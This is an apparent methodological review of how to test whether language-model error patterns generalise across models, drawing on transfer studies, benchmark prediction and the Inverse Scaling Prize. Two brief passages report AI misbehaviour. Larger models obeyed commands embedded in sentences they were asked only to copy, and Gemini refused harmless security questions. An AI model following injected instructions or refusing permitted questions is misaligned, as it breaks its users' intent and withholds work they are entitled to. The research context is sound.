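Kim and colleagues gave four tasks to each of five small open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5 (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

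- Write functions in MLIR, a language used inside compilers.
- Write molecules as strings of text. The molecules had to be chemically valid and resemble drugs.
- Summarise conversations between employees and a personnel department without revealing names or other private details.
- Write TypeScript functions that compile.

The filters found concentrated errors. One filter for Qwen2.5-7B checks for just three operators that do not exist in MLIR and triggers on about a third of that model's invalid functions. The next table gives the average catch rate of each model's filters on that model's own failures and on those of the other four models.

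| Task | Own failures caught | Other models' failures caught | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 69.4% | 24.4% | 0.35 |
| Molecules | 56.7% | 13.9% | 0.24 |
| Summaries | 83.4% | 68.1% | 0.82 |
| TypeScript | 68.6% | 65.3% | 0.95 |

In MLIR, models mostly made different mistakes, even within one family. The filters learned from Qwen2.5-14B caught 84.8% of that model's failures but only 11.8% of Qwen2.5-7B's. The filters learned from Llama transferred better, catching 45.5% of Qwen2.5-14B's failures, because one of them catches operators with the wrong number of inputs, which was Qwen2.5-14B's most common mistake.

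The low ratio for molecules is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues judged whether each molecule was insufficiently drug-like by comparing it with the other molecules from the same model. The same molecule could therefore count as a failure for one model and a success for another, which might by itself lower the transfer ratio.

Summaries transferred well because nearly every model's main failure was to reveal a name, and names tend to follow the same few phrases. One filter matches "named", "called" or a similar phrase followed by a capitalised word.

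TypeScript has the highest ratio, but false alarms inflate it. One filter learned from Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that begins with a space or a blank line. This works for Qwen2.5-1.5B because its outputs that begin this way are almost always empty functions. Gemma, however, often puts a blank line before a good program, so the filter rejects most of Gemma's outputs, good and bad, including every failure. Without this filter, the catch rate of Qwen2.5-1.5B's filters on Gemma falls from 100% to 56%.

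The transfer table counts only the failures caught, so it doesn't show this problem. Gemma's programs compiled 95% of the time, so 500 of them contain 25 failures and 475 successes. If the whitespace filter flags at least half of the successes, fewer than 10% of the programs it flags are faulty. PALLA's 1% limit could not prevent this, because PALLA had not checked the filter against Gemma's valid programs. The limit also applies to each filter separately, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had 132 filters for TypeScript, which together could reject far more than 1% of valid programs.

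Gemma distorts the ratio in another way too. With only 25 failures to learn from, PALLA found almost nothing useful, and Gemma's filters caught 4% of its own failures. This lowers the average for own failures and so raises the ratio. The same filters caught about 54% of the other models' failures on average, which gives Gemma a nonsensical transfer ratio of more than 13. If we leave Gemma out of the full table of model pairs, the ratio falls from 0.98 to 0.85. (That table does not quite reproduce the published averages. It puts Qwen2.5-14B's catch rate on its own failures at 43.6%, while the summary has 74.4%.)

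TypeScript errors probably transfer better than MLIR errors, because several models left out punctuation or return values. Measuring how much better requires each filter's false-alarm rate on each target model.

### Difficulty as the score to beat

A pattern can predict errors better than random guessing and still reveal little, because some questions are hard for almost every model. For example, "fails on questions with several steps" may just mean "fails on hard questions".

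*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. An AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the first task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a risk of 0.9. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly, and 18 are ties because both attempts were at the same task. Its AUROC is therefore $(81 + 9)/100 = 0.90$. Within either task it is 0.50, because the predictor has no information about why one attempt failed and another succeeded.

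Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses the general case as

$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failure–success pairs in which both answers come from the same model and the same problem. If each model answers each question once, $\lambda$ is zero and the overall AUROC measures only how well the predictor ranks different problems. Bulut rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's internal state after its first four tokens. The rebuilt predictor scored 0.849 overall and 0.496 within a problem, which is no better than guessing.

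Difficulty also predicted failure very well on real software tasks. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, studied 3,492 attempts by seven models at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real projects. They trained predictors to estimate from the first part of an attempt whether it would fail, and these reached an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.63. They then ignored the attempt and scored each problem by the share of 16 other models that had failed it, which reached 0.92. Adding a predictor's score to problem difficulty and the model's overall ability hardly changed the AUROC. In one typical case the change was −0.001, with a 90% interval from −0.003 to 0.

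The right difficulty baseline for an error pattern depends on the claim being tested. To test whether one model is unusually bad at negation, a researcher can estimate each question's difficulty from other models' results, then check whether negation still predicts the target model's failures among equally hard questions. The estimate must exclude the target model's own results, because otherwise it would partly reflect the failures being predicted.

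This comparison is too strict for a claim about models in general. If negation causes trouble for every model, the other models' failures already reflect it, and the pattern will appear to add nothing. A fairer baseline for such a claim uses properties that could be recorded before the models answered, such as the subject, the length of the question and the number of steps. Bulut used such a baseline for mathematics problems, consisting of the topic, a human difficulty rating, simple counts from the text and the identity of the model. This baseline scored 0.83, and adding 15 measurements from the start of each attempt raised the score only to 0.85.

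Human difficulty ratings alone would make a weak baseline. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes difficulty for people from a particular model's expected success rate, and the two can differ widely. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relation between the question writers' difficulty labels and how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

Pooling the answers of several target models creates a similar problem. Weaker models fail more often, so a pattern that only reflects a weak model's style will seem to predict failure. When Shi and Assunção compared different models' attempts at the same problem, the identity of the model alone gave an AUROC of 0.72, while their predictors reached about 0.60. When the generally stronger model was the one that failed, the predictors scored about 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Scoring each target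 model separately before averaging avoids this problem.

A pattern that beats the baseline may still not be useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated stopping an agent early whenever a predictor indicated that it would fail. Stopping early saved resources only if the predictor's AUROC within a task reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, but the early predictors they tested scored 0.50 to 0.55.

### Models and datasets are the sample

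The simplest source of uncertainty is having too few failures. Only nine of Gemma's 500 summaries revealed private details. Gemma's filters caught five of them (55.6%), and Kim and colleagues put the 95% interval at 22% to 89%. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 failures. If 2% of answers fail, the researcher must collect about 4,800 answers.

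*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a larger population of questions. The standard error of an average score over $n$ independent questions is then $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(s)/n}$, where $s$ is the score on one question. If several questions concern the same passage, they are not independent, and the true standard error is larger. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

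Repeating a question adds less information than asking a new one. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured the correlation between repeated answers to the same coding question and found values from 0.59 to 0.95, depending on the model. With a correlation of $\rho$, $K$ runs of one question give as much information about the wider population of questions as $K/(1+(K-1)\rho)$ separate questions. Fifty questions run five times each are therefore roughly as informative as 52 to 74 questions run once.

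Even a correct error bar over questions covers only questions like those in the benchmark. In the negation example, the older model's 20-point gap has a 95% interval of about 13 to 27 points. If the answer key is faulty, the true gap is zero, which is outside that interval.

In *Can We Count on LLMs?*, Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell an example that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Suppose people handle nouns and verbs equally well, but an experimenter picks a few of each and the chosen nouns happen to be easy. With enough participants, the advantage for nouns will be statistically significant, and the result will replicate with new participants given the same words. Another experimenter with different words could find equally strong evidence of an advantage for verbs. Clark called this mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because the experimenter treats a sample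 of words as if it were the whole language. Testing more models on one benchmark repeats the mistake, with models as the participants and questions as the words.

Ball and colleagues showed how large the effect can be with GPT-4, a much older model than those in use now. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in lists of 20 words, using 500 lists for each version of the task. GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time. Rewording the request raised this to 76.2%, and replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 lists, about four points either way, does not account for variation caused by such changes.

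In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2020) extends the argument beyond words. Psychologists routinely account for differences between participants, but seldom for differences between the stimuli, tasks or research sites they also want to generalise over. Yarkoni argues that this omission can greatly increase the rate of false findings.

For error patterns, the corresponding units are models and datasets. Suppose a pattern's gap in error rates varies between datasets with a standard deviation of $\tau$. With $D$ datasets of $n$ questions each, the variance of the average gap is

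$$\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Dn},$$

where $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance that comes from the questions within one dataset. Adding questions shrinks only the second term. If $\tau$ is 10 points, three datasets leave a standard error of at least 5.8 points, however large they are. Variation between models adds a similar term, which only more models can reduce.

In PALLA's results for MLIR, Kim and colleagues give an average catch rate on other models of 24.4%, with an interval of 22.2% to 26.6%. But the rates for individual pairs of models range from 6% to 45%, so such a narrow interval must describe uncertainty about the outputs, not about the choice of models. If we instead treat the five source models as the sample and average each one's results on the other four, a rough 95% interval is 14% to 35%. Even this may be too narrow, since three of the five models belong to the same family.

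A sign test is a quick check that accounts for the number of datasets. It counts how many of them show a gap in the predicted direction. If the pattern were useless, the gap on each dataset would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of success on all of three target datasets would then be $(1/2)^3 = 0.125$, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. With five datasets, the chance of success on all of them would be $(1/2)^5 \approx 0.03$, and the chance of success on at least four would be 0.19.

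The sign test ignores the size of the gaps, but a t-test takes it into account. With gaps of 8, 10 and 12 points on three datasets, a one-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.007, which is the chance that a useless pattern would produce a result at least this strong. Gaps of 2, 10 and 18 points have the same average but give a p-value of about 0.08 because they vary more. The t-test assumes that gaps follow a bell curve across datasets, and three datasets are too few to check this.

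Larger collections allow a mixed model, a regression that estimates several kinds of variation together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST report AI 800-3, recommend this approach for benchmark results. One version for error patterns is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(e_{imd}=1) = \alpha + u_m + v_d + w_i + (\beta + b_m + c_d)\,z_i.$$

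Here $e_{imd}$ is 1 if model $m$ fails question $i$ in dataset $d$, and $z_i$ is 1 if the pattern flags the question. The logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. The terms $u_m$, $v_d$ and $w_i$ allow for weak models, hard datasets and hard questions. The coefficient $\beta$ is the pattern's average effect, and $b_m$ and $c_d$ describe how far that effect differs between models and between datasets.

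The spread of $b_m$ and $c_d$ matters as much as $\beta$ does. If $\beta$ is 1 and the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 1, about one new model in six will show the opposite pattern, even with no variation between datasets. For example, *DEPART* (2026) analysed seven models on about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, and estimated how performance depends on the number of pieces into which a model splits each word. The effect ran in opposite directions for different models, so the average was close to zero and a single pooled estimate would have hidden both effects.

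Comparing models question by question is sound for a claim about two named models, such as whether one makes more negation errors than the other, but it doesn't support a claim about untested models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends this method, partly because it bases the inference on many questions instead of a few models. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages bias models that act as judges, found a consistent effect in 12 models from five providers and still declined to extend the result to other model families.

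Running one test over questions and another over models may not adequately cover both kinds of uncertainty, even if the pattern passes both. Psychologists tried the equivalent with words and participants, accepting a result if both tests succeeded. In simulations, *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) found that this rule could produce more false findings than the stated error rate allows.

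### Testing many patterns

Most searches produce a list of patterns. The longer the list, the more likely a useless pattern is to pass a transfer test by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 patterns and a threshold of 0.05, each pattern would need a p-value below 0.0025.

Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real effects. The researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Shi and Assunção applied it to 50 comparisons.

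Testing a single pattern on several target datasets creates the same problem. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) warns that counting the datasets with a significant result does not limit the chance of a false claim. It proposes testing whether an effect exists in at least $u$ of the $N$ datasets. In one version, the researcher multiplies the $u$-th smallest p-value by $N-u+1$. Suppose five datasets give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.40. For "at least three" the result is $3 \times 0.01 = 0.03$, which passes at the 0.05 level. For "at least four" it is $2 \times 0.03 = 0.06$, which does not. The conclusion applies only to those five datasets, whereas the sign test treats them as a sample from a larger population of datasets.

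Correcting for many patterns makes significance hard to reach when there are few datasets. With five target datasets, the smallest p-value a sign test can give is 0.031. Testing two patterns lowers the first threshold to 0.025, so neither could reach significance even if it went in the predicted direction on every dataset. Testing twenty patterns would require at least nine datasets. A researcher with few target datasets should therefore use the source data to choose one main pattern to test.

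## Holding out models, including newer and stronger ones

To rule out a quirk of the source model, a researcher needs target models that had no influence on the pattern. Four designs meet this need, listed from weakest to strongest.

- Rechecking failures: take the questions that the source model failed and look for the same mistakes in other models' answers to them.
- Leave-one-model-out: find the pattern using every model but one, test it on that one, and repeat for each model.
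- Leave-one-family-out: do the same, but leave out all of a developer's related models together.
- Later release: fix the pattern, then test it on models that come out afterwards.

Any of these designs can use a target model stronger than the source models, and whether the target is stronger can matter more than which design is used.

### Rechecking one model's failures

For *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (2024), Prakash, Lee and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 900 questions about everyday computer security, such as how to choose a password or remove malware. Five researchers compared the answers with official guidance. They judged 415 perfect and 485 deficient in some way, then sorted the deficiencies into recurring patterns. For example, GPT-4 advised people to change their passwords regularly, which US government guidelines no longer recommend.

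To see whether the patterns were general, Prakash and colleagues also examined answers from Llama 3 and Gemini, but only to 172 questions that GPT-4 had answered imperfectly. Every pattern they had found in GPT-4 also appeared in the other two models, and they ended the analysis there. This is good evidence that models from three developers make these mistakes, but it can't show how often Llama and Gemini make them. They publish no error rates for those two models because rates from selected questions could mislead.

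Questions that one model fails tend to be hard for others too. Suppose half the questions are hard, and every model fails 80% of the hard half and 20% of the easy half, or 50% overall. Hard questions then make up 80% of the questions model A fails, so model B's error rate on the questions A fails is 68% ($0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2$). A researcher who tested B only on those questions would overestimate its overall error rate by 18 percentage points.

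The selection can also make a pattern appear in a model that doesn't have it. GPT-4 gave fully accurate, thorough and relevant answers to 44% of the 398 questions about a particular product or company, and to 60% of the other 502. Product or company questions therefore make up about 53% of the questions it failed on those criteria, but only 44% of all the questions. Suppose Llama is equally likely to fail either kind. In a sample drawn from GPT-4's failures, about 53% of Llama's failures will still be on product or company questions, so Llama will wrongly appear to be weaker on them.

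Finally, the sample leaves out mistakes that other models make on questions GPT-4 answers well. Gemini sometimes refused harmless questions, such as which passwords are most common. If GPT-4 had answered the same question perfectly, the sample did not include Gemini's refusal.

A random sample of the same size would have avoided all three problems. It would have contained 172 of the 900 questions, about 93 of them GPT-4 failures and 79 successes.

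### Leaving out one model at a time

In principle, leave-one-model-out chooses the pattern without using the target model's failures. Saban's FailureScope study, which grouped benchmark tasks by which models failed them, illustrates the design and shows how information about the target can still leak in. The procedure has five steps.

1. Build a table with a row for each task and a column for each of 18 models, recording passes and failures. Saban ran six of the models on all six benchmarks. For the other 12, older open models, Saban took results from an archived public leaderboard that covered only three of the benchmarks.
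2. Keep the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) failed.
3. Fill each gap in the table with the average of that model's known results.
4. Combine each task's row with a numerical summary of its text, giving the row nine times the weight, and group similar tasks into clusters.
5. Remove one model, rebuild the clusters from the other 17, and predict in which clusters the removed model will fail more than half the tasks. Repeat for each model.

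Leaving the tested model out when forming the clusters can make a large difference. In one experiment, Saban used a small sample of a model's answers to rank the clusters from its weakest to its strongest. The score was Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the estimated and true rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. With ten tasks, the score was 0.94 when the tested model was included in forming the clusters and 0.33 when it was left out. With 50 tasks, the scores were 0.88 and 0.81. When the model was left out and the 50 tasks were chosen at random, the score was 0.34.

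Saban compared three methods for the prediction in step 5. Majority vote predicts that the removed model will fail where most other models fail. The nearest-model method copies the record of the most similar model, and the third method combines the records of the five most similar models. Averaged over the 17 models that Saban could score, the AUROC for ranking clusters by risk was 0.74 for majority vote, 0.88 for the nearest model and 0.84 for the five nearest.

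With the five-nearest method, AUROC for individual models ranged from 0.51 for Yi-34B, which is no better than guessing, to 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini. All six models that Saban ran directly scored at least 0.947, so given the overall average, the other 11 must have averaged about 0.77.

Majority vote, which relies on weaknesses common to most models, did worst, so these results do not show that the same weaknesses appear in every model. The nearest-model method needs only one source model that resembles the target. Its success suggests that most models in this collection have a close match, but the next model released may not.

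### Leaks in a leave-one-out test

Even the score of 0.88 may be too high, because removing a model from the clustering doesn't remove all of its influence.

The four leading models' failures also determined which tasks entered the study. If GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku all passed a task in the set, GPT-5.4 must have failed it. So when GPT-5.4 is the model left out, its result on that task can be inferred from the other three. Saban describes rebuilding the clusters for each target model, but not the list of tasks. A researcher could fix this leak by choosing the tasks again for each target, using only the remaining models' failures. The other 14 models don't have this problem, since their results did not affect the choice of tasks.

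Another weakness is that 55.2% of the table's results are missing. All the missing results belong to the 12 leaderboard models, whose columns make up two thirds of the table, so about 83% of the entries for those models are filled-in averages. This doesn't leak the target's results, because each average comes from the model's own column, but it can create clusters unrelated to ability. If all six directly tested models fail two tasks, and no leaderboard model has a result for either, the two rows are identical, even if one task is about business ethics and the other about Python. Saban found that knowledge questions from MMLU often shared a cluster with programming tasks from MBPP, and attributed this to a common pattern of failure across models. The filled-in averages could produce the same grouping.

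Saban also chose two settings, the weight given to the text and the minimum cluster size, using data from all 18 models. The stated criterion was how compact and well separated the clusters were, not how well they predicted failures, so this leak is probably small. (Three of the other five text weights did better on that criterion in the published results, which leaves the reason for the choice unclear.)

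Saban does not specify how the nearest model is found, and this could be a larger leak. If the search uses all of the target's results, it selects the source model that already agrees best with the results to be predicted. Finding the nearest model on separate questions would fix this, and few questions may be needed. *Anchor Points* (2023) reports that a neighbour found from ten random questions matched the target's answers almost as well as the true nearest model did.

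The most serious doubt is whether the answers were marked correctly. Saban's counts imply that all four leading models failed 453 of the 500 MBPP tasks and 356 of the 500 MMLU questions. That is 71% of the MMLU questions, whereas four models guessing independently among the four options would all be wrong on about 32% ($0.75^4$). On ARC, another multiple-choice test, at least one of the four failed only 39 of 500 questions. Faulty marking explains these results better than a lack of knowledge or skill in the models.

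Leave-one-model-out can't detect such a fault if it affects both the source models and the target, and the fault would even make prediction easier. Saban gives failure rates for nine example clusters. In each cluster, the rates for the four leading models are either all above 50% or all below it, so any of these models would be easy to predict from the other three.

Even without leaks, the design would have three limits. First, leave-one-model-out tests a procedure for finding patterns rather than any particular pattern, because each round produces its own clusters. All 18 models contributed to Saban's final list of 25 clusters, so only a 19th model could test that list. Second, any two rounds share 16 of their 17 source models, so 18 rounds provide less evidence than 18 separate studies would. Third, the design ignores release order. It predicts Llama-2 models from a collection that includes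 Llama 3 and GPT-5.4, whereas someone testing a new release has only older models to learn from. Saban notes that the targets came from the same range of ability as the source models, and does not claim that clusters built from models of 7 to 70 billion parameters would work for GPT-5-class systems without being rebuilt.

### Leaving out a family, or the strongest models

When GPT-4o-mini was the target, GPT-4o remained among the source models, but Yi-34B had no closely related model in the collection. Saban attributes the poor predictions for some older models to their sparse data, but the lack of a closely related model could also matter, since related models tend to fail on the same questions. Leaving out the target's whole family removes the advantage of having a related model among the sources.

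The best evidence on model families and stronger models comes from a related problem, benchmark prediction. To save money, researchers run a new model on a small part of a benchmark and use older models' results to estimate its full score. Most methods learn how success on particular questions relates to success on the rest. Like error patterns, they therefore depend on regularities in older models' failures across questions. The evidence is indirect because these methods predict a total score, not individual failures.

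*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) compared such methods on results from a public leaderboard of 448 open models. Each method learned from 30 source models and used a target model's answers to a tenth of the questions. In one test, the targets came from the same population as the source models. In another, they came from a family with no members among the source models, such as Qwen or Llama. In a third, the source models came from the weakest 50% and the targets were the strongest 30%. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

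| Method | Same population | New family | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative questions with regression (mRMR++) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| Statistical model of question difficulty (gp-IRT) | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Representative questions (Anchor Points) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| Average of random questions | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Random questions with a learned correction (AIPW) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

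(The new-family results cover six of the seven benchmarks.)

Testing on a new model family made little difference. The best method's error stayed at 1.9 points, probably because other families in the collection had models of similar ability. The test may also have been easier than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues grouped models by the leaderboard's family names. These names mostly identify the developer, so a model that another organisation had built from Llama could remain among the source models when the Llama family was held out.

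Stronger target models were much harder to predict. The best method's error grew about sixfold, and all six methods that relied on learned structure did worse than averaging a random sample. Learning from the weakest 70% of models instead of the weakest 50% reduced the best method's error only to 8.6 points. Kendall's tau between the predicted and true rankings also fell, from 0.84 to 0.51 for mRMR++ but only from 0.77 to 0.76 for the random sample.

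Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, had already found the same problem on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models on each. Each method could use the target model's answers to 50 questions. When source and target models came from the same population, averaging the scores on 50 random questions gave a mean error of 4.8 points, and fitting a regression to the same kind of sample reduced it to 2.9. When the source models were the weakest half and the target models were the top 30%, the mean error was 4.6 points for the average and 13.6 for the regression.

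A simplified example shows one way this can happen. Suppose the source models' true scores average 45%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score on 50 random questions has a chance error of about 7 points, so part of any unusually high score is probably luck. The best straight-line rule therefore keeps only about two thirds of each model's distance from the average:

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 7^2} \approx 0.67.$$

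The rule works well for another model from the same population. But a new model with a true score of 85% typically gets about 85% on the sample, and the rule lowers that to $45 + 0.67 \times 40 \approx 72\%$, 13 points too low.

In this example, a larger sample would mostly remove the problem, since luck would affect each score less. But when Zhang and colleagues raised the sample from 50 to 200 questions, the regression's error fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, while the error of the plain average fell to 2.0, so something else must also contribute. Questions that separate weak models may provide little information about strong ones. Bowyer and colleagues note that a much stronger model may pass every question their method selects, in which case the results can't distinguish it from an even stronger model.

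The one learned method that usually beat random sampling, AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting), uses older models only to adjust the new model's own results. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions and the new model answers a random $n$ of them. AIPW uses those answers and the older models' results to predict the new model's score on every question. The estimate is

$$\hat{s} = \bar{s}_{\text{sample}} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{g}_{\text{rest}} - \bar{g}_{\text{sample}}\right),$$

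where $\bar{s}_{\text{sample}}$ is the new model's actual average on the sample, and the two $\bar{g}$ terms are its average predicted scores on the remaining questions and on the sample. If the predictions are 13 points too low everywhere, the error cancels. If they contain no useful information, the correction is close to zero on average. Zhang and colleagues found that AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of 19 benchmarks with stronger targets, although its mean error was only slightly lower, at 4.0 points against 4.6.

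A researcher can use an error pattern in the same way. In the negation example, the older model's error rates can help the researcher decide how many questions of each kind to give a new model. The researcher then estimates the new model's error rates from its own answers. Assuming that the new model has the same 20-point gap would repeat the mistake of the regression methods.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts models' missing benchmark scores from their other scores, found higher-scoring models easier to predict than lower-scoring ones. Predictions were also better when the training data included a model closely correlated with the target or models released shortly before it. The difficulty in the other two studies may therefore come from targets being stronger than any model in the source data, rather than from strength alone. If so, a pattern found in last month's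 best models is more likely to hold for the next release than one found in two-year-old models.

*Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) finds that random samples often represent a benchmark well but give unstable results. It also measures how much easier or harder a sample is, on average, than the full benchmark. Giving the old and new models the same questions keeps a difference in difficulty between samples from being mistaken for a change in the models.

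### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. The contest received 99 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes, but no submission met the standard for a first or second prize. Although the models are now very old, the contest deliberately held some of them back, and other researchers later repeated the winning tasks on a larger model, so it shows what can happen to a pattern when much stronger models arrive.

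Contestants had to show results on GPT-3 models. The organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that contestants could not select examples that suited the quirks of one model series. For most winning tasks, the trend held in most of the model series. But first-round contestants received results on various models and could revise their tasks for the second round, so any private model whose results they saw was no longer fully held out.

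McKenzie and colleagues also had people answer at least 50 examples from each winning task, and their answers matched the answer key 98% to 100% of the time. This check was needed because a faulty key could produce inverse scaling by itself.

One winning task, NeQA, tested negation. Its creators took existing multiple-choice questions and used a program to insert "not" after "is", which reversed the correct answer. One question asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. Small models answered roughly at random. Larger ones increasingly chose answers like "dog", and in many model series, including GPT-3, Gopher and all the Anthropic models, accuracy fell below chance.

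*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) repeated all 11 tasks with Google's PaLM models, using the same prompts and scoring. The largest model had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training computation of any model in the original comparison. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, including NeQA, performance first fell and then rose as models got larger, and on the remaining task it improved throughout.

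Wei and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test directly, that each task contains an easier distractor task. In NeQA, that would be answering the question as if the "not" were absent. Under this hypothesis, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task and so consistently choose the wrong answer, and the largest models begin to do the real task.

The weakness remained after the reversal, as even the best PaLM result on NeQA was close to guessing. The claim "larger models handle negation worse" had failed, but "models often fail negated questions" was still true. The same answers would therefore count as a failed transfer for the first claim and a successful one for the second.

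The result also depended on which model was tested. On a task about choosing useful new information, the trend continued in PaLM, but GPT-4 did well. On another task, Memo Trap, models had to end a famous phrase with a word other than the usual one. PaLM's accuracy fell overall as its models grew, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model. A researcher who tested only PaLM or only GPT-4 could have drawn the wrong conclusion about how general either pattern was.

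A third task shows that a pattern can transfer to many models and still be hard to interpret. Models had to judge whether a conclusion followed from its premises. For example, if any pet of John's would be a dog, and John has no dog, then John has no pet. Smaller models scored near 100%, larger ones near 0%, and GPT-4 again near 100%. But the correct answer to every question was "Yes", so a model could score 100% by always answering "Yes" or 0% by always answering "No". The fall and recovery might therefore reflect changes in which answer the models preferred rather than in how well they reasoned. Adding questions whose correct answer is "No" could separate these explanations, but testing more models on the same questions could not.

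Some failures appear only in stronger models. In one winning task, models had to copy or capitalise sentences without obeying any commands inside them. The smallest models could not copy the sentences. Performance improved up to about $10^{21}$ training operations, after which larger models began to follow the commands. Someone who had studied only the smaller models would have seen performance improving and had no reason to expect this failure.

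### Testing on models that do not exist yet

PaLM was a later and stronger model, but nobody had committed in advance to testing the winning tasks on it. A researcher can make that commitment, for instance by promising to test the next release from each of four developers. This prevents the researcher from choosing favourable models after seeing the results. The commitment should also cover the questions, prompt, grader and score.

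Researchers should rerun the source models alongside the new ones, so that a change in the testing software isn't mistaken for a change in the pattern. Reporting each new model's gap next to its overall error rate also helps readers see whether the pattern weakens as models improve.

McKenzie and colleagues released the winning datasets, so later models could have been trained on them. A later model might then do well because it had learned those particular questions. Keeping some questions private makes this less likely.

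Very strong models may also fail too rarely for the researcher to estimate the catch rate precisely. The researcher can write harder questions, some that fit the pattern and some that don't, instead of collecting thousands more answers. But this changes the dataset as well as the model, so the source models have to answer the new questions too.

A researcher who can't wait for new releases can imitate the test with existing models by choosing a cut-off date, finding the pattern using only the models released before it, and testing on the rest. The researcher can repeat this with several cut-off dates. This is weaker than testing on new releases, because the researcher may already know how the later models behave, but unlike ordinary leave-one-model-out, it never uses a newer model to predict an older one.

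## How far related models count as separate tests

Testing a pattern on ten related models can amount to fewer than ten separate tests. If the models are unrelated, a pattern with no predictive value has about a one in a thousand chance ($1/2^{10}$) of predicting the correct direction for all ten, according to the sign test. If the models are lightly altered copies of one parent model, the chance is close to one half because they will nearly always agree.

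Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Francis Galton noted in 1889 that societies are not independent cases, because they share histories and borrow from each other, so a custom that appears in ten of them may have arisen only once. According to *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022), anthropologists, biologists and linguists all first responded by choosing samples with balanced ancestry. Biologists later included the family tree in their statistical analysis.

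Language models can share errors for several reasons.

- Training data: developers use much of the same public text, so their models can learn the same misconception.
- A parent model: many open models start from the weights of another, such as Llama, and further training may leave the parent's errors in place.
- Distillation: a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs.
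- Similar ability: even unrelated models will tend to pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones.

Related models do not always share an error. In one experiment from *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher model wrongly stopped a list after the seventh item in 8.0% of its answers. Students trained with the forward KL objective, which pushes a student to cover everything the teacher might write, made the error in 99 of 6,400 answers (1.5%). Students trained with reverse KL, which mainly corrects what the student already tends to write, made it in none of 6,400.

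### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of more than 350 models on three datasets:

- 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, with answers from 349 models
- 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, with answers from 71 models
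- 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, which 20 models rated for fit.

When two models on the leaderboards both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option at an average rate of 0.60 on Helm and 0.423 on Hugging Face. If models picked at random among the wrong options, they would agree on $1/(k-1)$ of the questions with $k$ options. That is one third on Helm, where every question has four options, and 0.127 on Hugging Face, where most have ten. On the CVs, the differences between model and human ratings were also strongly correlated across models.

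In a regression on pairs of models, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate on Hugging Face, and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By the published coefficients, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often on Helm than two models of average accuracy, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

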